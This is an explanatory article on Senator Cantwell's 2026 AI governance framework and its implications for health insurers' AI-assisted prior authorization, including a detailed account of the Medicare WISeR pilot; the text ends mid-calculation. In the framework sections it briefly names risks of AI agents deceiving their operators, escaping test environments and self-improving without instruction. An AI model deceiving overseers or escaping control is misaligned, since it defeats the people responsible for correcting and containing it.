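# Senator Cantwell's AI governance framework and what it means for health plans

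## Prior authorization and the use of AI in it

On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing artificial intelligence (AI), without legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Most of the principles concern the most capable AI models, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) also lists human oversight of "consequential AI", which shapes decisions about jobs, credit or health care. The framework is relevant to health insurers because many of them use AI when deciding which care to pay for. Cantwell had already demanded changes to a federal program of AI-assisted review in April, according to *In Letter to RFK Jr., Cantwell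 Demands Changes* (2026), from her office.

That program and the insurers' own reviews both rely on prior authorization, which requires a payer to approve a service before the patient receives it. Without that approval, the payer may refuse to pay. Prior authorization is one part of utilization management, which includes all the ways a payer checks whether patients need care and whether their coverage includes it. Payers make these checks before care, during it (concurrent review) and after it (retrospective review), according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy organization KFF. Some checks are clerical, such as whether the patient belongs to the plan or whether the contract excludes the treatment. The contested checks concern medical necessity, meaning whether a service is reasonable and needed for the patient's condition.

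### From the doctor's order to the appeal

Suppose a 78-year-old woman breaks a hip, has surgery and is ready to leave the hospital. Her doctor orders three weeks in a rehabilitation facility. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private health plan that covers her in place of traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Her plan requires prior authorization for the stay, so the hospital's staff send it a request with the surgeon's notes, the physical therapist's assessment and her medication list.

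Someone at the plan first confirms her membership and benefits. A reviewer, often a nurse, then compares her records with the plan's coverage criteria, including whether she needs skilled care every day and whether she could get it safely at home. If the records meet the criteria, the plan approves the stay. If they seem to fall short, the reviewer can ask for more documents or pass the case to a physician, since federal Medicare Advantage rules require a health care professional to review any denial based on medical necessity.

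The plan might approve only part of the request, such as seven days of care, and review the case again on the sixth. In *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions*, a policy memo to Congress, Patrick and Adamala (2025) count such a reduction as an adverse decision, along with delays and early terminations, because the patient gets less than her clinician asked for.

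If the plan refuses, the hospital can resubmit the request with fuller records, which makes sense when the problem was missing paperwork. Alternatively, the patient and her doctor can appeal, first to the plan and then to an independent reviewer. Patrick and Adamala estimate that appeals take 15 to 30 days or longer, while a rehabilitation stay usually lasts from days to several weeks. Medicare Advantage plans must decide urgent appeals within 72 hours, which reduces the problem for patients who know to ask. Patients who win a standard appeal may get approval only after the weeks when rehabilitation would have helped most.

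Requests like hers are very common. Medicare Advantage insurers made an estimated 49.8 million prior authorization determinations in 2023, according to KFF figures that Patrick and Adamala cite. They denied more than 3.2 million requests in full or in part, or 6.4 percent, down from 7.4 percent the year before. In some periods, plans reversed about three quarters of the denials that patients or providers appealed. But few people appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the reversal rate is a weaker guide to the average denial than it seems. A sample of denials is a fairer guide. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the federal health department found that about 13 percent of the denied requests it sampled had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held for the 2023 denials, plans denied about 400,000 such requests that year.

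### Where software can act

Software can handle several steps in the hip patient's case. It can find the therapist's findings in her long file and match them to each coverage criterion. If everything matches, it can approve the stay immediately, with no person involved. It can sort the remaining cases, sending some to a nurse and others straight to a physician. It can also recommend a denial or a shorter stay than the doctor ordered. *AI could help health plans simplify prior auth, comply with regs*, from the consultancy Deloitte, describes the hopeful version, in which AI searches the records for evidence of medical necessity and approves requests automatically, though clinicians would still oversee it.

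A mistaken automatic approval costs the payer money, while a mistaken denial deprives the patient of care or delays it. Sorting and reading can also do harm, since a summary that leaves out the patient's dizziness on standing can settle the case before the nurse opens it. For this reason, Patrick and Adamala define an "AI-influenced determination" broadly, as any coverage decision in which a tool supplied an input, a constraint or a default recommendation, even if a person made the final call.

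Much also depends on which kind of software does the work, and people apply the word "AI" to at least three.

Rule-based software follows conditions that people have written down. A rule might approve rehabilitation if the patient had hip surgery within the past week, needs therapy every day and lives alone. The same facts always produce the same answer, and an auditor can read the rule. KFF notes that health insurers have long used such decision trees to generate approvals. They work poorly for patients whose circumstances the rule's writer did not foresee. Rule-based software can also deny care at scale without any AI in the modern sense. KFF describes a case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of using an automated process to deny claims in bulk, without judging medical necessity in each case. The administrator settled, and a fund now compensates patients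 for improperly denied claims.

Developers train a predictive model on the records of thousands of earlier patients, together with an outcome such as the length of their stay or the plan's decision. The model finds statistical patterns that link the records to the outcome and uses them to produce a number for a new patient, such as 12 days or an 85 percent chance of approval. That number may be a good average but wrong for the individual patient. Patrick and Adamala give the example of a tool that predicts a four-day recovery when a physician would notice details in the patient's record that call for a longer one.

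The choice of outcome matters as much as the math. KFF points to research on algorithms that used health care spending as a stand-in for health care need and greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the system had spent less on patients who had less access to care. Similarly, a prior authorization model trained on a plan's past decisions learns to repeat them, including mistaken denials, and a test against those same decisions will count the repeated mistakes as correct.

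Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can work with the ordinary prose that makes up much of a medical record, which the older kinds of AI handle poorly. They can summarize a hundred pages of clinical notes, find the sentence that bears on a criterion, and draft the letter that explains a decision. But they can also miss a relevant line, or state something that isn't in the record as confidently as everything else. A single product may use a language model to extract the facts, written rules to apply the criteria, and a predictive score to decide who handles each case. Of these three, only the language model is closely related to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which most of Cantwell's principles address.

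Hospitals and doctors also use AI, according to KFF, to write up patient visits, prepare prior authorization requests, and choose billing codes that bring higher payments. Patients can use it to draft appeal letters. Better data links will make these uses easier. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports that federal regulations will soon require some health plans to exchange prior authorization data electronically with providers and patients, and that two insurers' associations want every plan to use a common data format. A plan's AI system may then review a request that another AI system wrote, with only a brief look from a clinician on each side.

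### Why the two forms of Medicare differ

If the woman with the broken hip had stayed in traditional Medicare, her doctor probably would have sent her to the facility without having to ask for approval. The difference is largely due to who pays for care and who gains from withholding it.

Traditional Medicare pays for most outpatient care service by service, so doctors earn a fee for each additional procedure, and the government pays most of it. This rewards overuse because doctors are paid even for wasteful procedures and patients bear little of the expense, though any particular procedure may be warranted. Medicare has accepted that risk for most services and relied on checking claims. It has required prior authorization only for a short list of items, such as some medical equipment and certain outpatient procedures.

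In Medicare Advantage, the government pays the plan a set monthly amount for each member, with more for sicker members, and the plan pays for their care. The plan keeps what it does not spend, within federal limits on its margin. This rewards underuse of care. A plan that refuses needed rehabilitation may have to pay for a second hospital stay, and unhappy members can switch plans during annual enrollment. These risks discourage denials, but they come later, while a denial saves money immediately. Many plans also still pay doctors for each service, which gives doctors a reason to do more when the plan has a reason to pay for less. Those incentives conflict in prior authorization. Plans say it prevents waste, and critics say it rations care. It is impossible to tell from the incentives alone who is right about a given request.

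The difference between the two programs has begun to narrow. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced AI-assisted prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states, through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, sharply criticizes the pilot but sets out the reasoning behind it, which is that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order too much and that traditional Medicare has used prior authorization "very sparingly". Private contractors, not health plans, carry out the reviews. DHInsights reports that opponents see this separation as incomplete because the technology vendors that automate reviews for Medicare Advantage plans could do the same work for the government.

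### How many health plans use AI

The best available count is a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators. It found that 84 percent used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance business. KFF, which cited the survey as recent in May 2026, lists utilization management, prior authorization and disease management programs among the uses. The share of companies using AI in prior authorization can't be higher than 84 percent and may be much lower, because the figure includes companies that use AI only for other purposes, such as finding diabetic members who have missed a checkup. The figure is also a share of companies rather than of patients or decisions, and it does not separate tools that approve requests from tools that recommend denials.

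In Deloitte's 2026 survey of the health care outlook, 93 percent of health plan executives expected AI to add value by automating prior authorizations. This is a forecast rather than a measure of current use, and the executives have budgets to defend, but it shows where plans are likely to spend money. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on an index in which 60 percent of payers had employees using "shadow AI", tools that the employer has not approved. If some of those employees work on coverage reviews, their plan would not have a full list of the AI used in its own decisions to give regulators.

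The trend in where health plans use AI is clearer than the numbers. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), insurers spent years applying AI to claims for care that patients had already received, and are now moving it into earlier decisions about which patients to flag, which treatments to approve in advance, and what care to recommend. An error in these earlier decisions can change a patient's treatment, whereas an error in a claim for past care leads to a dispute over a bill.

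It is harder to say whether the spread of AI has raised denials. DHInsights mentions a 2024 report which found that Medicare Advantage plans denied more prior authorization requests after they brought AI into the process. The timing fits the critics' suspicion but doesn't prove it, since plans may have tightened their criteria at the same time, and the share of unfavorable decisions across all services fell between 2022 and 2023. The insurers' associations, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, responded to such concerns in the 2025 comment letter that Word & Brown describes, writing that medical professionals would continue to review any denial that an automated system recommends. This assurance covers only denials, so a plan could still approve requests without human review. It also implies that at least some of their members' systems recommend denials, which the survey figures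 do not establish.

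## What Cantwell's framework says

One passage in Cantwell's framework points toward a federal requirement for human review broader than the insurers' promise or the existing Medicare Advantage rules. Most of the document concerns other dangers, such as AI systems that help people build weapons or that escape their operators' control. The Senate Commerce Committee says the principles are meant to guide both legislation and executive action. Federal agencies could therefore act on some of them without waiting for Congress.

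### Standards and testing for frontier AI

Under the first principle, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, would write safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The committee's release lists the risks: AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; automated self-improvement; and AI agents that escape the secure environments where developers test them. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review. NIST would also write specialized standards for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and would update its standards as AI changes.

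Congress has yet to define "covered models", the framework's term for the models that need an audit. They are described as models that "could cause catastrophic harm", but a company could not tell whether that applied to its model without a threshold, such as the computing power used in training. Congress would also have to choose an enforcer. NIST mostly publishes guidance that companies adopt voluntarily or that other agencies turn into rules, so enforcing a NIST standard would require either new powers for NIST or another agency that can punish violations. Open-source models are another difficulty because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

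Cantwell's earlier AI bills also relied on NIST but were less strict. In 2024, when she chaired the Commerce Committee, she and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorized an AI Safety Institute at NIST, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*. The committee approved the bill, according to its *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, but it never became law. Roll Call reports that earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write NIST's AI standards center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The October framework keeps NIST central but makes the standards mandatory.

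Under the second principle, government and independent experts would test covered models continuously, and developers could not release a model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met those standards. According to *美參議員提AI治理框架 醫療保險業面臨嚴格審查* (2026), an article that the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 compiled from foreign news reports, audit firms would examine AI developers about as rigorously as accountants examine financial statements.

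A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might check whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, while outside testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators. At a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, Cantwell argued that the National Laboratories and federal experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security must lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

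AI audits modeled on accounting could share a problem with financial audits, in which companies pay their own auditors and the auditors don't want to lose clients. A bill would have to specify who chooses, pays and licenses AI auditors, and how much a developer could change a released model before it needed a new audit. Auditors are also in short supply. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that an independent private market for audits does not yet exist, so the government must do them at first and keep the authority to step in later. If Congress required audits before enough auditors were available, either releases would stall or the audits would be superficial.

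### Disclosure, liability and partnerships

The third principle would require developers to explain in plain language significant safety and security risks and what they have done about them, and to report serious incidents promptly. 商傳媒 gives runaway agents and failures of critical safeguards as examples. Roll Call adds "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The framework would also protect whistleblowers, according to 商傳媒. A batch of wrongly denied rehabilitation stays would probably not count as such an incident unless a bill widened the definition.

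商傳媒 reports that developers would bear civil and criminal liability for foreseeable harm and misconduct. The committee aide was more cautious, telling Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism "will have to come out during discussions" and could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. Both accounts could be accurate if the framework states a goal and leaves the legal details for later. Congress would still have to choose between fines, which go to the government, and a right for injured people to sue, which could compensate a patient who lost needed care.

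商傳媒 reports that health plans would share liability for harm from a vendor's AI tool if they lacked reasonable safeguards or failed to supervise it. This is probably the outlet's own commentary. Roll Call describes disclosure and reporting duties for frontier developers only, and *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) also describes the new rules as duties of frontier developers. Cantwell did not write the framework for insurers, so a special liability rule for them would be out of place. A general rule for every company that deploys AI could also make health plans liable, but Roll Call mentions no such rule.

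The fourth principle, public-private partnerships, is mainly about defense. Government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" to protect against AI-powered cyberattacks, and the federal government would help state and local governments protect critical infrastructure and essential services. Insurers have some interest in this because they hold the medical records of millions of people and, according to Rosanes, fewer than half of payers feel prepared for AI-assisted cyberattacks. But the direct help that Roll Call describes would go to state and local governments, and Congress would have to fund it.

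### Human oversight of consequential decisions

The fifth principle covers children, workers and consequential decisions. Roll Call reports that the framework addresses children's use of AI products and funding for worker training, but gives no age limits, banned features or dollar amounts. These parts would matter to an insurer mainly as an employer.

The passage on consequential decisions matters more. As 商傳媒 summarizes it, AI systems that influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, health care and credit, should be transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human oversight.

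Each of these conditions could mean several things for the woman with the broken hip. Transparency could mean telling her that software recommended seven days instead of three weeks, showing her doctor which criterion she failed to meet, or giving a regulator the software's error rates. A notice saying only that AI was involved would satisfy the weakest definition of transparency but would not help her appeal. Fairness could mean that the plan applies the same criteria to everyone, or that the software makes mistakes equally often for different groups of patients, which is much harder to achieve and check.

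Human oversight is only meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to change what the software recommends. If a doctor signs a stack of denials in an afternoon, the plan could report that a person had reviewed every case, but the review would not meet that standard. A bill would have to specify whether a person must review approvals as well as denials, and whether the review must come before the patient hears the decision. It would also have to assign the duty to provide oversight to either the plan that makes the decision or the vendor that sells the software. If the English text is as broad as the Chinese summary, the duty might extend to tools that only sort or summarize files, since these also influence decisions.

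商傳媒 also reports that the framework names the WISeR pilot, and links the pilot to concern about systematic denials of care. The article adds its own prediction that future legislation may require human oversight of AI-driven prior authorization. The remark that oversight is especially important in this area, because prior authorization can delay or deny needed care, also seems to be the article's own.

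This secondhand article is the only source for the claim that Cantwell mentioned WISeR, but there are reasons to believe it. Its description of the NIST standards matches the committee's published wording almost phrase for phrase, which suggests that the editors, or the reports they relied on, worked closely from the framework. Roll Call confirms that the framework covers AI in "consequential decisions", though its article does not mention WISeR. Cantwell had also demanded changes to the pilot in April, so it would be a natural example for her to use.

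The exact wording matters because citing WISeR as an example of a risk would commit Cantwell to much less than asking CMS to end it. Health plans do not run WISeR, so mentioning it does not show that Cantwell had their own reviews in mind. A rule for "health care decisions" in general would cover both WISeR and health plans' reviews.

Lawmakers have often treated automated decisions and frontier AI as separate subjects. The California Assembly's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, describes automated decision systems as relatively simple tools that make predictions to guide decisions in specific settings. Frontier models have very different capabilities and can fail in different ways. U.S. Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, gives considerable attention to automated decisions in his AI agenda and objects to "black-box algorithms"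 that deny people mortgages, credit and health care, according to his office. Cantwell's framework includes this older concern, but its title and first three principles are about frontier AI, which helps explain why readers disagree about whom it covers.

Under the sixth principle, the federal government would lead other countries in adopting common AI safety and security standards. The principle's heading does not specify whether the standards would be binding or whether rivals such as China would take part. The answer matters to frontier developers, who sell the same models in many countries, but matters little to health plans, because American law governs their coverage decisions.

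### Would an audit reach an insurer's software?

商傳媒 concludes from the audit requirement that health plans would need to look carefully at the AI tools they develop and at the AI in their vendors' products. Doing so is sensible, but the audit requirement is a weak reason for it.

Audits would apply to covered models, which the available descriptions suggest are frontier AI. The committee's release connects the standards to catastrophic harm, and a Seattle Times report, republished as The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026), refers to audits of "the most advanced systems". Rule-based software that approves rehabilitation after hip surgery and a predictive model that estimates the length of a patient's stay are both automated decision systems in the California paper's sense. They cannot design a pathogen or break out of a test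 environment, so there would be nothing in them for a catastrophic-risk audit to test.

Suppose a vendor uses a frontier language model to read medical records and match them to coverage criteria. The model's developer would need an audit before releasing it, so the vendor and the health plan would be using a model that had passed. But the auditors would have checked whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of it. They would have had no reason to check whether it overlooks a therapist's note about dizziness, or whether the vendor's instructions push it toward shorter stays. It would be a serious mistake for a plan to treat the audit as evidence of clinical accuracy.

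Such an audit could still affect a plan indirectly. A delayed release might hold up a product the plan had ordered. If continuous testing found a serious fault in a model already on the market, the vendor might have to replace the model at short notice.

A company would come closer to falling under the requirement if it downloaded a powerful open-source model and retrained it on its own claims records. The bill's definitions would then determine whether the company had become a developer. Teaching a model to read insurance files does not make it better at designing weapons, which argues against a full audit. But retraining can weaken the original developer's safeguards, and a regulator might want someone to check for that.

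Congress could also define covered models by their use and include any system that shapes a consequential decision. This would fit the framework's stated aim of addressing "other AI harms" as well as catastrophic risks. But a small supply of auditors would then have to audit a great many hiring, lending and insurance tools, using tests designed for other dangers. The passage on human oversight is much more directly relevant to prior authorization software. It concerns how organizations use a system, so it could apply to an old, simple tool that no one would call frontier AI.

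### What commentators advise health plans to do

商傳媒 lists five measures that health plans should take to prepare. These are commentators' advice, not requirements of the framework. Some clearly relate to its principles, while others come from general ideas about good corporate compliance.

| Advice to health plans | Nearest basis in the framework | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
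| List every AI system that affects members' coverage, care or benefits | Human oversight of consequential decisions | Whether simple written rules count as AI |
| Review how people oversee AI in key clinical and administrative decisions | Human oversight of consequential decisions | What makes oversight "meaningful" |
| Tell members about the use of AI and offer them a human review | Transparency in consequential decisions | Whether members, doctors or regulators receive the information |
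| Add compliance duties, audit rights, incident notices and compensation for losses to vendor contracts | Developers' liability and duty to report incidents | Whether health plans share any liability |
| Make the board and senior managers responsible for AI, and keep records | None that is specific to health plans | Whether the law would regulate a plan's internal management at all |

The inventory has to come first, because a plan cannot oversee software it doesn't know it has. Rosanes reports that most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it, and a list based on purchase records would miss any shadow AI. For the hip patient, a useful inventory would include both the product that sorted her request and the one that recommended seven days, since an error in either could cut her stay short.

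Audit rights matter most when a vendor treats its model as a trade secret. Without them, the plan may be unable to learn how often the seven-day recommendation was too short for patients like her. A compensation clause protects the plan's finances if she sues, but she still loses the weeks of therapy.

Plans have reasons to do much of this even if Cantwell's framework never becomes law, because state and federal rules already apply to some uses of AI in coverage decisions. An inventory would be useful under almost any future law. Writing elaborate new notices for members is riskier, because Congress might prescribe different wording or require plans to notify doctors instead.

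### Rival proposals for frontier AI

When Cantwell outlined her framework, states, technology companies and the White House were already making separate, uncoordinated efforts to manage the same risks, according to Stiffler (2026) in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, is much closer to a finished law. It would apply to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with added duties for those with large revenues and AI budgets. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), it would require reports of critical safety incidents, make the largest developers retain a licensed independent verifier, and set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment if it presented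 an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

Cantwell is stricter about timing because she wants an audit before a covered model is released, whereas the House bill relies on the verifier's continuing assessment of a developer's safety practices. Her framework is also broader, since the House bill focuses on frontier developers and does not regulate the use of AI in coverage decisions. But Trahan and Obernolte have already specified thresholds, an enforcer and a maximum fine. If Cantwell adopted a similar computing threshold for covered models, an ordinary prior authorization tool would fall far below it.

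The White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Both sides accept that outsiders should examine frontier models, but they disagree about whether the law should require it.

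In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, objected that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go, and asked for mandatory audits and binding government standards. Binding standards might also help developers. In August, ARI (2026) reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. With a published standard, companies would at least know in advance what they had to show.

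### From principles to legislation

The committee aide told Roll Call that the framework could become more than one bill and that Cantwell's side plans to seek bipartisan support. Splitting it would make sense, since a senator who wants NIST to test frontier models may have no interest in how insurers approve rehabilitation. For now, the main negotiation is over an AI bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is working on without Cantwell.

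Cantwell and Republicans have some common ground. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which is close to independent audits. In December 2024, when Cantwell chaired the committee, she also reported Thune's AI accountability bill, *To provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* (U.S. Senate, 2024), to the full Senate.

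State law is the harder subject. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws, and Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework can help only if it preempts those laws. Cantwell has fought the broadest versions of preemption. In July 2025 she led the effort to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). She called a proposed five-year version "just another giveaway to tech companies" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). When President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, she criticized its "overly broad preemption" and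 called for a bipartisan national framework instead. That objection leaves room for narrower preemption, and a deal with Republicans may depend on how narrow it is.

The health care passage probably faces worse odds than the rest. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July 2026 to defeat a Democratic attempt to end the pilot, WISeR. Some Republicans who voted to keep WISeR might accept a requirement that a person review AI-assisted denials, because that is a smaller change than ending the pilot. Their support would be harder to win if the bill named WISeR.

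Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, but Cantwell's position depends only on which party controls the Senate. If Democrats hold the majority there when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, she is in line to return as chair of the Commerce Committee, where she could schedule hearings and decide which AI bills come to a vote. If Republicans hold it, she remains in the minority and needs the chair's cooperation to move a bill. Even as chair, she would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and the signature of a president who has favored voluntary commitments. A Medicare provision would also have to involve the Finance Committee, which handles Medicare law. Cantwell sits on that committee but is not its senior Democrat.

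## How the WISeR pilot works

WISeR, the pilot that Senate Democrats failed to end in July, covers 13 traditional Medicare services in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, which Cantwell represents. CMS started it on January 1, 2026, and plans to run it until December 31, 2031, in two three-year periods. Doctors could submit requests from January 5 for care on or after January 15, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

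The pilot's legal basis is a law that lets CMS test new ways of paying for care that might cut spending without lowering quality, and waive some Medicare rules for the test. CMS announced the pilot in a Federal Register notice of July 1, 2025, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services*. In the notice, CMS waived provisions that might have limited its use of prior authorization or its choice of who carries it out. CMS chose states with high spending on the selected services, in regions where it could compare them with similar states outside the pilot.

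A different private company reviews requests in each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. CMS first planned to use one company for each of four Medicare regions, according to its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). Applicants needed experience managing prior authorization for other payers, such as Medicare Advantage plans. The companies that already processed Medicare claims in these regions, called Medicare Administrative Contractors, still pay or deny the bills and handle appeals.

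### The 13 services

Five of the services are implants that stimulate a nerve to treat chronic pain, bladder problems, breathing failure, sleep apnea, or epilepsy and severe depression. Another five are procedures: epidural steroid injections, cement for fractured vertebrae, fusion of neck bones, destruction of part of a nerve to stop severe facial pain, and arthroscopic surgery to clean out an arthritic knee. The remaining three are devices for urinary incontinence, penile implants, and skin substitutes for leg and foot wounds that do not heal. Contractors in Arizona and Washington do not review skin substitutes, because their region no longer has a Medicare coverage policy for them.

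CMS looked for services that already had public coverage criteria, so contractors would have a written standard to apply. It also wanted services that are usually elective, that doctors rarely try first, and that cost Medicare enough to justify the expense of a review. It favored services with earlier reports of fraud, waste or doubtful benefit, and those whose approval would be easier to automate. The agency left out emergency care, care provided only to hospital inpatients, and care that would be dangerous to delay.

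The pilot covers only part of some services on the list. For some implants, contractors review the permanent device but not the trial before it. They review only one kind of neck fusion because an older Medicare program already requires approval for others. The pilot would not apply to the rehabilitation stay of the woman with the broken hip, even if she had traditional Medicare and lived in one of the six states.

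### One injection, from request to appeal

Suppose a man in Ohio with traditional Medicare has a herniated disc that sends pain down his leg. His doctor recommends an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug near the irritated nerve. The doctor can ask Innovaccer for approval first, or give the injection and have Innovaccer review the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS therefore calls prior authorization under WISeR voluntary. But unless the doctor has an exemption, the injection will face either prior authorization or a medical review before payment. Previously, only a small percentage of traditional Medicare claims faced a medical review before payment, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

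**Asking first.** The doctor's staff send the request to Innovaccer, or to the claims processor, which should forward it within a day. They identify the patient, the diagnosis and the procedure, and attach his records. For an epidural injection, CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) requires records that show, among other things:

- a history, an examination and a scan that point to a covered cause, such as a herniated disc pressing on a nerve;
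- pain that greatly affects the patient's life, measured on a scale that the doctor will use again at follow-up visits;
- at least four weeks of pain, and four weeks of noninvasive treatment that failed or that the patient could not tolerate;
- the place of the injection and the type of imaging that will guide the needle;
- a plan for no more than four sessions in that part of the spine in 12 months;
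- other treatment alongside the injection, including a rehabilitation or home exercise program.

Patients with acute shingles pain do not have to wait four weeks. For a repeat injection, the doctor usually has to show that the last one brought at least 50 percent improvement for at least three months.

These criteria come from existing coverage policy, so the doctor should already have the records. Software can easily check some criteria, such as the number of planned sessions, but others depend on how the doctor writes notes. If the doctor wrote that physical therapy did not help but gave no dates, the man may have met the four-week requirement without having the records to prove it.

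If the records meet the criteria, Innovaccer's software may approve the injection with no person involved. CMS wants such automatic approvals "wherever possible". An approval, officially called a "provisional affirmation", lasts 120 days. Medicare should pay the claim for an approved injection unless the claim contains a technical error or new information emerges.

A clinician with relevant expertise must review a request before the contractor issues a denial, or "non-affirmation". CMS has described the clinician's role in two ways. In its FAQ, CMS promises that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation against approval. The May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), written for the contractors, requires a clinician to conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request fails the criteria. That wording would allow software to recommend the denial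 first. The guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

Contractors should normally decide on a request within three calendar days, or within two if a longer wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. The count starts when the contractor receives the request, so requests sent through the claims processor may take longer.

If Innovaccer denies the request, it must explain why and point the doctor to suitable alternatives. The doctor can resubmit as often as needed, perhaps adding the missing therapy dates, and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. Each resubmission normally takes up to three more days.

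The doctor cannot appeal a non-affirmation, because Medicare has not yet ruled on a claim for payment. To get a ruling, the doctor has to give the injection and submit the bill, which Medicare automatically denies. The doctor or the patient can then appeal through the ordinary Medicare process, which begins with the claims processor rather than Innovaccer. Before the injection, the doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay and that the patient may owe the money. A patient who cannot take that risk has to rely on resubmission.

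If the doctor treats first, the man gets his injection without waiting, but the doctor risks not being paid. The claims processor suspends the claim and sends it to Innovaccer, which asks for the same kind of records. The doctor has 45 days to supply them, and Innovaccer has three days to decide once it has everything. If no records arrive, the claims processor denies the claim. A denial also stops payment for related services, such as anesthesia, though the doctor and patient can appeal.

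The requirement for a human clinician is less clear when contractors review a claim after treatment. CMS tells them to use technology and clinicians "as applicable" but doesn't repeat the explicit rule for non-affirmations.

Doctors with good records can earn an exemption from both routes. To qualify, a doctor must submit at least 10 requests during an assessment period of no more than a year, and the contractor must approve at least 90 percent of them. Contractors may lower the 90 percent threshold but not raise it.

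CMS checks the list of exempt doctors for any who are not in good standing. An exemption lasts at least a year. During that time, the contractor may ask for records on up to 10 claims to see whether the doctor still follows the rules. Doctors who lose the exemption get at least 60 days' notice.

### How contractors earn money

Medicare pays its ordinary claims processors for reviews according to what the reviews cost, as GAO explains. WISeR contractors receive a share of the spending that their denials prevent. For each denied request that qualifies, CMS uses this formula:

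*Payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier*

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid for visits involving the service in that state over the previous 12 months, adjusted to current local prices. It includes most other services billed for the same day but excludes the patient's share of the cost. CMS uses an average because no one knows exactly what a doctor would have billed for care that did not take place.

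The discount removes savings that Medicare would probably have made without WISeR. It equals the share of the state's 2025 claims for that service that Medicare denied as not medically necessary. The contractor receives 25 percent of what remains, adjusted by the quality multiplier.

Suppose the benchmark for the man's injection is $800 and the discount is 3 percent. The $800 is an assumption, since the contractor guide gives no dollar benchmarks, and the 3 percent comes from an illustration in the request for applications. The discount reduces $800 to $776, and a quarter of that is $194.

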